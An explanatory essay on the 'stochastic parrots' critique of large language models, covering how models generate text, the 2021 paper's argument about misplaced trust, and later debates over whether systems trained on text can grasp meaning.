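# The stochastic parrots critique: uncertainty and trust in generative language models

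## Language models and what the 2021 paper said

The stochastic parrots critique is a set of objections to large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that these models string words together by probability without reference to meaning, that developers train them on more text than anyone can inspect, and that readers will mistake the output for the words of someone accountable for it. The title compares the models to parrots because they produce words without reference to meaning, and "stochastic" means governed by chance. Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington and Timnit Gebru at the group Black in AI. The fourth author, Margaret Mitchell, signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" amid a dispute with Google over the paper. The paper appeared in March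 2021 at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, about 20 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

The critique includes the claims that language models do not understand what they produce and that people wrongly rely on the output. Either claim can be true without the other. People are right to rely on a pocket calculator even though it understands nothing, and clients can trust a well-informed human adviser too much.

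### How a language model produces text

A language model is a system trained to predict pieces of text, called tokens, from the text before or around them. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Most common English words are a single token, but words in other languages break into more tokens. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12 words of a German title by Einstein, including three for *Energieinhalt* ("energy content").

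The software splits the text it is given into tokens, replaces each token with a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a neural network. The network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. The estimate depends on the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have billions or trillions of parameters but may not use all of them for each prediction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token.

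A language model is trained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The model picks up a good deal of knowledge this way. Some arithmetic helps it predict the word after "The square root of 4 is", and Jurafsky and Martin add that a model whose training text often includes "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with men. Because training rewards agreement with the text, it rewards false continuations where the text is false.

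To generate text, a program chooses one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. Suppose the input is "The library closes at". The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity all but a few tokens have a probability of zero.

| Text so far | Possible next tokens | Random number | Token added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library closes at | five 0.50, six 0.30, noon 0.15, nine 0.05 | 0.63 | six |
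| The library closes at six | on 0.60, full stop 0.30, today 0.10 | 0.22 | on |
| The library closes at six on | weekdays 0.70, Fridays 0.20, Sundays 0.10 | 0.81 | Fridays |
| The library closes at six on Fridays | full stop 0.90, and 0.10 | 0.35 | full stop |

This way of choosing is called sampling. In the first row, "five" covers the range from 0 to 0.50 and "six" the range from 0.50 to 0.80, so a random number of 0.63 selects "six". The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the steps, 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.90, or about 3%. If the first random number had been 0.20, the program would have chosen "five", and every later prediction would have followed from that choice. The program never consulted the library's opening hours. The 0.50 beside "five" estimates how likely that word is to come next in a sentence like this one, not how likely this library is to close at five.

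Whoever runs the model also decides how to choose tokens from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. A setting called temperature, written T, changes how often less likely tokens are chosen by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the chance of "five" rises from 0.50 to 0.68 and that of "nine" falls below 0.01; at T = 2, the chance of "nine" rises to 0.12. Nucleus sampling discards the least likely tokens before drawing, and a cut-off of 0.9 removes "nine". *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, uses the example "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding completes it with "the capital of France", while unrestricted sampling can produce "accordion Tuesday gravel".

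### Base models, assistants and products

A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. It continues a document, which is often not what a user wants. When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, an early GPT model instead wrote "The small dog crossed the road." Developers therefore add post-training. In instruction tuning, they train the model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses, and training makes the preferred one more probable. The preferred response may be false. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce from a well-known dataset, the preferred answer falsely claims that Americans call all processed foods in bottles "smoothies". A later stage does reward correct answers, using tasks where a program can check them, such as mathematics problems.

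Post-training changes the same parameters that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the picture of it as a polite mask over an unchanged parrot. The assistant still generates text one token at a time, but from different probabilities.

A product is different from a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. Such a system may use retrieval, meaning that software searches a collection of documents and places the relevant passages in the input. If the input contains the library's web page, which gives a closing time of eight, then "eight" should get most of the probability. The system may also have tools. The model generates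 a command, such as one to run a calculator or a search, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the input. The system may also include checkers, which are programs that test an output before anyone acts on it. These additions can improve results considerably. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connects a language model to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

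Bender and colleagues wrote about base models. Their example of generated text comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020, before it turned its models into instruction-following assistants. They knew of larger systems that steer a model towards a style or topic, but argued in a footnote that steering is not the same as having something to communicate. One way to tell the difference, they suggested, is to ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output. Lin objects that "stochastic parrots" describes the training objective accurately and the deployed system badly. This objection is sound on competence, since evidence about GPT-3 alone cannot settle what a model with retrieval and a checker can do. It does not settle whether anyone is accountable for the output, because a search tool can supply the right closing time even if nobody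 has agreed to answer for a wrong one.

### From choosing among candidates to writing the answer

For most of their history, language models were used to rank candidate texts, not to write answers for people to read. In speech recognition, an acoustic model turns sound into candidate transcriptions, e.g. "the mail arrived late" and "the male arrived late", and a language model scores them by how plausible they are as English. The system outputs one of these candidates, all of which are attempts to transcribe something a person said. Bender (2023), in *ChatGP-why*, a talk on the uses of synthetic text, lists spelling correction and machine translation among the other early applications, and describes generative AI as such ranking systems turned "inside-out". Instead of scoring the plausibility of existing strings, the model is used to predict the next word.

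Classifiers are limited in a similar way. A program that labels film reviews as positive, negative or neutral has three possible outputs, and its owner can count how often each label is wrong. A generative model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁴, possible outputs of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list and check in advance. Evaluators have to collect outputs and judge them, and according to Jurafsky and Martin they now commonly use another language model to do the judging. The errors also differ in kind, since a bad ranking garbles something a person said, while a bad generation can be a statement that no one made.

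The same network can classify text or generate it, depending on how it is used. To classify a film review, a user can add "The sentiment is" to the end and compare the probabilities the network gives to "positive" and "negative". If the network instead keeps predicting words, it writes prose. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the field moved from classifying text to generating it in 2019, when researchers found that they could type a question into a language model and have it predict the answer.

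Bender and colleagues tell much the same history but see the novelty in the amount of training data and the reach of the applications. Their own account suggests that size alone cannot explain what is new. It includes an older model for translation from Arabic, in effect a table of how often short word sequences occur, with 1.8 trillion different sequences, as large a number as any in their survey of modern systems. But the worry about misplaced trust depends on a model generating text, and this one only ranked translations produced by other software, so it gave readers no speaker to imagine.

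### The plan of the paper

The 2021 paper, subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", opens by describing how large the models had become. Google's BERT (2019), which fills in missing words and was mostly used for labelling and classification, had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of text, and Google's Switch-C (2021) had 1.57 trillion and 745 gigabytes. From BERT to Switch-C, the number of parameters grew about 4,600-fold and the amount of text less than 50-fold. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has since reached 2.8 trillion parameters. It was the largest open model at its release in July, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that gains come increasingly from post-training and from extra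 computation at the time of use.

Bender and colleagues first consider the environmental harm and financial cost of large language models, and their main concern is who bears them. Rising seas threaten the Maldives, yet nobody was building similarly large language models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. Expensive training also shuts out researchers without large budgets. Bender and colleagues ask researchers to report energy use and to judge models by efficiency as well as accuracy.

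Even a very large training set of web text may not represent humanity, because the selection narrows at each step: some people are not online, others leave sites where they are harassed, crawlers miss pages with few links, and filters remove more text. A fixed collection also becomes outdated as social movements change how people speak. Developers who collect more data than they can document create what the paper calls documentation debt.

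The third problem is misdirected research. BERT and its successors had achieved striking scores on tests meant to measure language understanding, so researchers concentrated on these models. About 26% of the papers that Bender and colleagues sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT. But other researchers had shown that models could exploit accidental cues in the test questions, and that carefully editing the questions exposed this. Bender and colleagues ask whether the field has learned anything about building machines that understand language if a system can pass such a test by manipulating linguistic form (the letters and words, apart from what they mean). Work on beating the tests also took effort away from other methods and from languages that lack huge datasets.

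The paper only then turns to stochastic parrots and the risks of synthetic text. Readers attribute meaning and intent to any fluent text in a language they know. This makes them vulnerable to stereotypes and abuse that models repeat, propaganda that extremist recruiters can easily generate, and fluent mistranslations that readers blame on the original author. Some of the other risks the paper lists don't depend on this tendency. An attacker who extracts personal details from a model's training data knows the text comes from a model, and a biased model inside a hiring filter could do harm without anyone reading text it generated.

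The recommendations ask for forethought:

- Developers should budget for documentation when they plan a dataset, and collect only as much data as that budget covers.
- Before building, a team should hold a "pre-mortem", an exercise borrowed from business in which members suppose that the project has failed and work backwards to the causes.
- Developers should involve the people a system will affect, including those who never use it themselves, through methods such as panels of people with relevant experience.
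- Researchers should spend less effort on leaderboards and more on how machines achieve a task and how they will fit into society.

These points don't depend on whether machines can understand language. A dataset is easier to correct if its contents are documented, however capable the model trained on it turns out to be. Bender and colleagues also did not call for an end to language models. They discuss automatic captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, which had improved partly because of such models, and suggest looking for other ways to provide the same benefit. If large models prove necessary, they suggest limiting misuse through regulation and detectable watermarks in generated text. Their strongest warning is about applications that believably imitate humans, and they want developers to understand how these would affect society before building them.

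The paper addresses researchers in language technology, and it mostly treats synthetic text as something that other people put in front of a reader, not something that hundreds of millions of people would seek out. In her 2023 talk, Bender said the four had not foreseen how enthusiastic the public would be or how readily companies would offer a single model as a machine for everything. When asked how it felt to see her predictions come true, she said they had been warnings.

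## The argument about misplaced trust, step by step

The argument about trust is in section 6 of the 2021 paper, which has the heading "Stochastic Parrots". Bender and colleagues wrote it as continuous prose and did not number their steps, but it comes to five premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model learns from linguistic form alone.
2. Its text therefore rests on no communicative intent, no model of the world and no model of the reader.
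3. People read fluent text as if a speaker meant it and answered for it.
4. Text can become more fluent without becoming equally more reliable.
5. Nobody need answer for what the text says.
6. Deploying such a model at scale therefore causes foreseeable harm.

The claim about form comes from the paper's preceding section, where the authors describe a language as a system of signs, each pairing a form with a meaning. The training data contain only the forms, so in their view a model has no access to the meanings. Bender and Alexander Koller had defended this view in 2020, partly with a thought experiment about an octopus.

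Communicative intent is what a speaker means to convey to a listener. If someone says "It's cold in here" to a friend sitting beside an open window, the friend can work out that the speaker wants the window shut, even though the words don't mention a window. The friend relies on what both can see and on a guess about what the speaker wants. Bender and colleagues hold that all human communication depends on shared knowledge of this kind, and that a language model has none because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

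Readers do the same with writers they have never met, forming a rough picture of who wrote the text and what that person takes for granted. An essay in ACM Queue borrows the literary theorist Terry Eagleton's example of a London Underground sign that reads "Dogs must be carried on the escalator". Taken alone, the sentence could mean that nobody may ride without a dog. Passengers don't read it that way, because they know who puts up such signs and why. According to Bender and colleagues, people also read a model's output this way, so they supply much of the coherence they find in it.

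The paper offers less support for the fourth premise, about fluency and reliability. Older models predicted each word from about five preceding words or fewer, so they could track only nearby text. GPT-3 could stay on topic for paragraphs, which removed a warning sign, but those paragraphs could still be false. Bender and colleagues also cite machine translation research in which more fluent output changed how faithful people thought a translation was.

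They also observe that synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person or organisation being accountable for it. They want someone to be responsible for its truth, and they add that knowing who is speaking helps to settle what words mean. "This mushroom is safe to eat" is advice when a botanist says it, but only a line of dialogue when an actor does. Gebru has since applied the point to companies in 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview for a Chinese news site, where she warned against letting "runaway" models excuse them from responsibility.

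### Which premises the conclusion needs

The warning about trust applies in full even to a machine that understands. Suppose a machine understands medicine as well as a good doctor does, wants its patients to recover and keeps in mind what each of them already knows, so that the first two premises are false of it. It still gets one answer in 200 wrong, because symptoms can mislead and journals contain errors, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. The company that sells it accepts no responsibility for its advice, yet patients read each answer as they would a letter from a doctor who could lose her licence. If the machine answers two million questions a day, 10,000 of those answers are wrong. Some patients will act on them, and nobody has a duty to find out which patients do.

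Text is not dangerous merely because the system that produces it lacks understanding. At many railway stations, software joins recorded words into announcements such as "The train to York is eight minutes late." The software has no intentions and no awareness of who is listening, but passengers are right to rely on it as long as the operator supplies accurate train data, corrects mistakes and deals with complaints.

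The warning therefore rests on the third, fourth and fifth premises. If people treated a model's text as an unsigned draft and checked it before use, its errors would do little damage. If reliability kept pace with fluency, good prose would be a fair guide to good information. The harm depends less directly on the premise about accountability, since misleading text can hurt people even when a company answers for it. But when no one is accountable, no one has to look for the errors, warn readers or pay for the damage, and readers who assume that someone is accountable are mistaken, whatever is going on inside the model. The argument also needs an unlisted premise, that people act on the text in matters where errors can do serious harm and no other check catches them in time.

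The claims about form and intent still give a reason to expect that fluent text may be unreliable. In the interview published by Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) in *Unsafe AI for Education*, Bender said that a model only ever works out a likely next word, and that if the result is true or useful, "that's by chance". This is too strong if it means that truth and falsehood are equally likely, because a model that learns from mostly true sentences will tend to produce true ones, and post-training on checkable tasks rewards correct answers directly. But the objective of predicting text does not itself distinguish a true sentence from a common falsehood, so Bender has grounds to expect errors in polished prose. Researchers can test that expectation by counting a model's errors and comparing them with how reliable its text appears to readers, without settling what the model understands.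 The result may well differ from one task to another.

### Four readings of "stochastic parrot"

Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". The phrase has since been used for several claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post, lists seven, from the view that models merely string tokens together to the view that they lack a soul. Four readings matter most for the argument about trust.

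Some people take the phrase "stochastic parrots" to mean that models copy their training text, but the 2021 paper gives this reading little support. It does discuss attackers who extract memorised personal details, but as a separate risk. In the 2025 interview, Bender explained that "stochastic" means the output is randomised and so not verbatim. She said the authors did draw on the image of the bird, but that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor. Correct output that appears nowhere in the training data, such as a working program for a new task or a proof of an unsolved problem, would be evidence against copying. Models now produce such output regularly, and the forum post cites their performance in research mathematics. "Stitching together" does suggest recombination, but that claim is hard to test unless someone specifies how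 long the pieces are, since every English sentence recombines the same 26 letters.

On another reading, a model has learned only which forms tend to follow which, and nothing about the things they describe. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* presents one version of this, the claim that models are Markov chains, and rejects it. A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state. Any model that reads a limited number of tokens is strictly a Markov chain if its whole input counts as the state, so the label settles less than the post suggests. The way a model arrives at the probabilities matters more. An older model looks up counts of short word sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of five tokens, and no one has ever written most of them, so counts alone can't provide probabilities for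 them. A neural network computes its probabilities instead, and may form internal representations of the subject as it does so.

Researchers could find evidence of such representations in a model that has only seen lists of chess moves. If some of its internal numbers track where the pieces stand, and altering those numbers changes its predicted moves to suit the altered board, the model is using more than the order of the moves. Good performance on test questions after researchers remove accidental cues would also be evidence. The paper strongly supports this reading. It denies that text from a model rests on any model of the world, and it cites tests with edited questions as proof that language models do not understand language. Because its argument relies on experiments, later experiments could count against it.

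The reading closest to the paper's wording is that a model lacks grounding or intent. Grounding is a connection between words and something outside language. Evidence for it could come from a system whose descriptions change correctly when a camera image or sensor reading changes. Evidence for intent is harder to specify. It might come from a system that keeps trying to get a particular point across, rephrases it when a listener misunderstands, and stops once the listener understands. But no behavior could convince someone who thinks that intent requires consciousness.

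The artist and writer Salvaggio (2026) went through the defining passage line by line and found it hardest to accept the claim that the text involves no model of the reader. Developers use human ratings to fit a model's answers to an imagined reader, so the text does reflect somebody's idea of an audience. Salvaggio also notes an easy rebuttal, that much of the training text consists of people sharing thoughts with others, and replies that the text preserves the form of that sharing but not the intent behind it. He is also not persuaded by the example of a system that consults a live timetable to say whether a train has left, because the timetable reaches the model as more text. He may be right about meaning, but the lookup still makes a large difference to a passenger deciding whether to run.

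Steering a model towards a style or topic can make its output appear to have a purpose, but the paper's footnote on steering distinguishes this from communicative intent. A railway company might steer a model to write cheerful messages about delays, and a message would meet that requirement whether or not the train was late. A clerk who tells passengers that the 9:15 is late wants them to know it, and will correct herself if she learns that it is on time. The footnote's test is accountability for the truth of the output, which is a good guide to whether to trust a message but a poor guide to intent. An anonymous hoaxer intends to communicate but is accountable to no one, and a company could accept liability for everything its software writes without the software having any intent to communicate.

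Finally, the phrase can mean text that nobody is accountable for. Salvaggio's working definition combines this with the previous reading: fluent text produced with no informed intention and no accountability. Evidence that a model is not a parrot in this sense would lie outside the network, in a person or organisation that readers can find and that must correct errors and bear the consequences. The same model could be a parrot on an anonymous website but not at a newspaper where an editor checks and signs each article. Accountability is absent from the defining sentence, but it comes up repeatedly in the surrounding argument and again in the paper's conclusion.

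*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* calls the accountability claim "unkillable" because no engineering advance can refute it and only society can grant a model the standing of someone who gives reasons. This is true if the model itself must be accountable. But Bender and colleagues' footnote allows the deploying organisation to be accountable instead, and an ordinary contract or statute could make it so.

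### Whether the label still fits

Critics also dispute whether the definition covers current systems. The 2021 paper defines language models as systems that learn by predicting strings of text. In *polly wants a better argument*, segyges argues that a critique limited to such systems no longer describes the leading ones, which also learn from images and from rewards for successful answers, and that extending it to them goes beyond its premises. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) likewise ties the phrase "stochastic parrots" to models that only predict text and calls them nothing like today's. This is a serious objection to the premise that models learn from form alone. It does not affect the premises about readers, reliability and accountability, because they do not depend on how developers train a model.

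Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think the parrot metaphor suited early models but is no longer useful, because newer reasoning models write out intermediate steps, test them and revise them before answering. These models gain information from their own output, which a parrot does not. Kempt and Lavie still consider the models ungrounded and their reasoning brittle, and they do not concede that machines reason as people do. The metaphor was meant to prevent misplaced trust, but they worry that it leads people to underestimate what the software can do, leaving them more exposed to its risks and less inclined to demand regulation. They offer no survey or experiment to show that this happens.

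### GPT-3 on the Wagner group

The paper's main example of synthetic text comes from McGuffie and Newhouse, who were studying how extremists might use GPT-3. They entered a prompt about a Russian mercenary group, and GPT-3 continued it as a series of questions and answers. Its answer to the question of who leads the Wagner group was a biography of Dmitry Utkin. McGuffie and Newhouse reported that each of their examples came from a first or second attempt, so they had not picked the best of many outputs.

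Bender and colleagues present the biography as an example of coherent, on-topic text and do not comment on whether it is true. Much of it is false. The Moscow Times (2021) described Utkin that December as a 51-year-old former lieutenant colonel in military intelligence, so he could not have been born in 1971. Lursoft, a Latvian data company, hosts a copy of the European Union's sanctions entry for Utkin, which lists his date and place of birth and an address.

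| Claim in GPT-3's answer | What is known |
|---|---|
| Utkin leads the Wagner group | He was its military commander; Yevgeny Prigozhin owned and financed it |
| Born in 1971 | Born in June 1970 |
| Lives in Moscow | The sanctions entry gives an address in Pskov |
| Former officer of the GRU, Russian military intelligence | Correct; he served until 2013 |
| Commanded the special forces unit "Vostok" | He commanded the 700th detachment of the GRU's 2nd brigade |
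| Member of parliament since 2016 | Accounts of his career include no such seat |
| Adviser and later deputy to Ramzan Kadyrov, head of Chechnya, apparently before 2004 | Utkin was a GRU officer throughout those years, and Kadyrov became head of Chechnya only in 2007 |
| Has led units in eastern Ukraine since 2014 | Broadly correct; Wagner fought there from 2014 |
| His troops are fighting in Syria | Correct; Wagner fought there from 2015 |

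The true and false statements are equally specific and confident, so a reader who did not know Utkin's career could not have told them apart by their style. That supports the premise about fluency and reliability better than the paper's discussion does. The opening claim is also ambiguous, because "leader" could mean either the commander or the man who paid for everything, Prigozhin, whom a well-informed person would probably have mentioned.

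One answer doesn't show how often GPT-3 was wrong, or how later systems that can look Utkin up would perform. It also doesn't establish that GPT-3 had no model of the world. A person who half remembered the careers of several Russian officers might write much the same biography, and someone could produce a flawless one by copying an encyclopedia. The example didn't involve a misled reader either, since McGuffie and Newhouse knew that GPT-3 had written the text.

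### The mistranslated greeting

The paper's other main example did have a victim. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post that said "good morning" in Arabic. Machine translation had turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

The police took the software's words for the man's own, which is the mistake the third premise describes. He was harmed by a translation he had neither chosen nor read. The case differs from the Wagner biography in that a real person had written something and meant it, as Bender and colleagues point out. The software changed the meaning of his post, which still carried his name, and the police held him accountable for a threat he had not made.

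The arrest is weaker evidence that growing fluency makes matters worse. The mistranslation was only a couple of words long, and a clumsier rendering of the same threat might have led to the same arrest. Bender and colleagues also suggest that large models could make long mistranslated passages so coherent that readers would miss the oddities that now alert them to errors. This prediction is reasonable, but a two-word greeting is too short to confirm it. The case also doesn't depend on whether the software understood Arabic, since a competent human interpreter can misread a phrase too. The police could have questioned an interpreter about the translation, or asked another Arabic speaker to read the original post before making the arrest.

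## Whether a system trained on text can grasp meaning

The claim that a language model has no access to meaning comes from Bender and Koller's 2020 paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *Climbing towards NLU*, published eight months before the parrots paper. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees and whatever its design. They were objecting to researchers and journalists who wrote that BERT or GPT-2 "understood" language.

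### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. Understanding an utterance means getting from e to i. One expression can pair with several intents: "It's cold in here" can be a complaint about the landlord or a request to shut the window. The sentence's conventional meaning, that the temperature is low, stays the same, and the listener has to work out the intent from it. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window, a bank account or an imaginary world.

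In their best-known illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

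The octopus manages small talk, because its replies only have to be coherent. Then the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, but it has noticed that messages about mangoes and nails look similar and used to get the answer "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. She accepts it because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, an angry bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to say. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

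Bender and Koller also give two plainer examples. In the first, a model trains on all the well-formed Java programs on a public website but never sees their inputs or outputs, and someone then asks it to run a program. In the second, a model trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and someone then asks it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are ridiculously unfair, but their point is that the training data lack what the tests require.

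The argument has three premises: meaning links expressions to something outside language, the training data contain only expressions, and nothing in a set of expressions reveals what they are linked to. The conclusion is that a system trained only on expressions cannot learn meaning and therefore does not understand.

The third step is the weakest. A person who found a thousand shop receipts in an unknown script could work out which sign stood for which digit, because only one assignment would make all the totals correct. The receipts are pure form, yet they reveal something about quantities. Bender and Koller could rightly reply that this person already knew what numbers were, but the highly intelligent octopus in their thought experiment can presumably count too.

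Bender and Koller also use the story to predict that a form-only system would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because people keep having new things to say and the system would need to memorise endless replies. Current assistants give usable advice on bears and catapults. This does not refute the argument, because they are not trained on form alone, but it makes the bear scenario a poor test of whether a system understands. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) similarly argues that the octopus test has severe drawbacks like those of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person.

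### Whether meaning needs contact with the world

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first step. They say the octopus argument assumes that words get their meaning from the things they refer to, and that this is often false. "Justice" does not refer to a physical object, and "aphid-sized accordion" makes sense even though no such thing exists. A postage stamp could be made of glass, exist only online or, for intelligent ants, consist of a scent. It would still be a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. In this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, and text contains plenty of evidence about those relations. The octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like, but it has other parts.

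Bender and Koller had anticipated something like this. They granted that networks capture which words are similar in meaning, but called similarity "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". The disagreement is partly about what to call "meaning", but conceptual role theory also faces a substantive problem, because a web of relations has to connect to the world somewhere. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) defends the relational view with the work of the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak. Yet Mańczak himself held that a few words cannot be defined by others without going in a circle, so people must take their meanings as self-evident. A system that has only read text lacks those meanings.

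The gap between what a model learns from text and what it needs to grasp meaning may be small. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained on text learned much about which colours are close to which. They also cite work in which a few examples linking words to the world let models line up their internal structure with the real one. If these findings hold widely, a text-only system captures much of how things relate to each other and mainly lacks the links between its representations and the world.

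Both papers describe text as a projection but draw opposite conclusions. Bender and Koller say that the islanders' messages project their intents into words, and that recovering the intents from the words is hopeless. Piantadosi and Hill reply that physicists can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a many-dimensional system from measurements of a single quantity over time. The physics shows that recovery is possible in some cases, but not that it is possible for language.

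### Whether a model's words refer to anything

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) raise a different objection. They accept that meaning requires reference and ask where reference comes from. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing, but if a student called Luke texts the same words, he has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke's word refers to Peano even if the only sentence he has read about Peano was wrong, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to the man. Similarly, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech".

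If Luke needs no experience of Peano, a language model may not need any either. People used the words in its training text to refer to things, and the model's output may refer to the same things because of that history. Mandelkern and Linzen think the answer depends on whether a model belongs to the linguistic community, and they do not claim to have settled it. They also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself does. Their argument leaves much of Bender and Koller's intact, because a word can refer to Peano even when its user understands almost nothing about him. But it helps explain what was wrong with GPT-3's biography of Dmitry Utkin. If the name in it referred to the real man, the text was worse than gibberish because it made false claims about him.

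Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that borrowed reference is not enough. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". Whether she is talking about an animal or sports equipment depends on which she meant. If she mistakes a cricket bat for an animal, what she said is false, even if everyone else can see her mistake. Her intention therefore fixes the meaning, even when her listeners would choose another. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this from ambiguous words to all words, since any string of sounds could have meant something else. They add that language models have no such intentions, and conclude that the models' output is, strictly speaking, meaningless.

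Sita's case is persuasive, but the premise that models lack intentions needs more support than an account of how they are trained. If a model's internal state differed between the two senses of "bat" and controlled what it wrote next, a defender of the premise would have to explain why that state is not an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from output that is meaningless in their sense. A reader could therefore agree with their whole argument and still have good reason to rely on a particular answer.

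### What mathematics says about learning from text

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill and colleagues ask whether a learner can work out which expressions have the same meaning if it sees unlimited text and can also ask whether two expressions are equal in a given context. They prove that it can if each expression always has the same value. If the value changes with context, as with a variable in a program, the task can become uncomputable, which means that no program could do it in every case. The claim that meaning cannot be learned from form is therefore true of some languages and false of others. English has many expressions that change with context, such as "she" and "here", but the proof does not show that a learner would usually fail.

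Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, measure how much is lost. They write M for the meaning a speaker intends, U for the utterance and C for everything else about the situation, including the earlier conversation. H stands for uncertainty, measured in bits:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains once someone has the utterance. The first term on the right is the part that would remain even if that person also knew the context, and the second is the part that context would remove. If p is the probability of recovering the right meaning from the utterance alone, and there are |M| possible meanings, then

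p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(|M| − 1)

where H₂(p) is a correction of at most one bit. The more uncertainty the words leave, the lower the ceiling. No amount of training raises it, because it depends on the language and not on the reader. If half of all people who say "A bat is stuck in the window" mean the animal, nobody who sees only the sentence can be right more than half the time.

Cheng and Cotterell tested the bound on 904,996 short lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can drop a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and about a fifth of the lines had a dropped pronoun. The task was to identify which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant. The calculated ceiling was about 93%. A simple rule that copied the pronoun if there was one, and otherwise guessed "I", scored 85%. Six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, including three trained on images as well as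 text, did little better than the rule.

This supports Bender and Koller on intent, since viewers use the scene and the characters' relationship to tell who is meant. But the limit applies to any reader of an isolated line, including a fluent Mandarin speaker. A chatbot usually has the earlier conversation too, and Cheng and Cotterell leave that case for later work. They also point out that a program may be able to extract a meaning from a network's internal numbers even if the network never uses it.

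### Evidence from inside the networks

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, thinks thought experiments cannot settle whether a system trained on text can grasp meaning. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), she argues that researchers should examine whether a model's internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

An early experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of moves. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, and each move was one of 60 tokens. After training, only about 0.01% of the network's predicted moves were illegal. The team then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the state of each square from the network's internal numbers. The probes had an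 error rate of 1.7%. To check that the network used this information, the team altered the numbers to represent a different board. The predicted moves changed to fit the new board, with about 0.1 errors per position on average, compared with 2.7 when the numbers were left unaltered.

Othello-GPT was trained on form alone, in this case sequences of moves, so it is direct evidence that predicting sequences can produce a model of what they describe. The network contains a representation of the board that researchers can edit, and a table of which moves tend to follow which would have no such representation. However, Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, and the network could not have recognized a physical Othello board.

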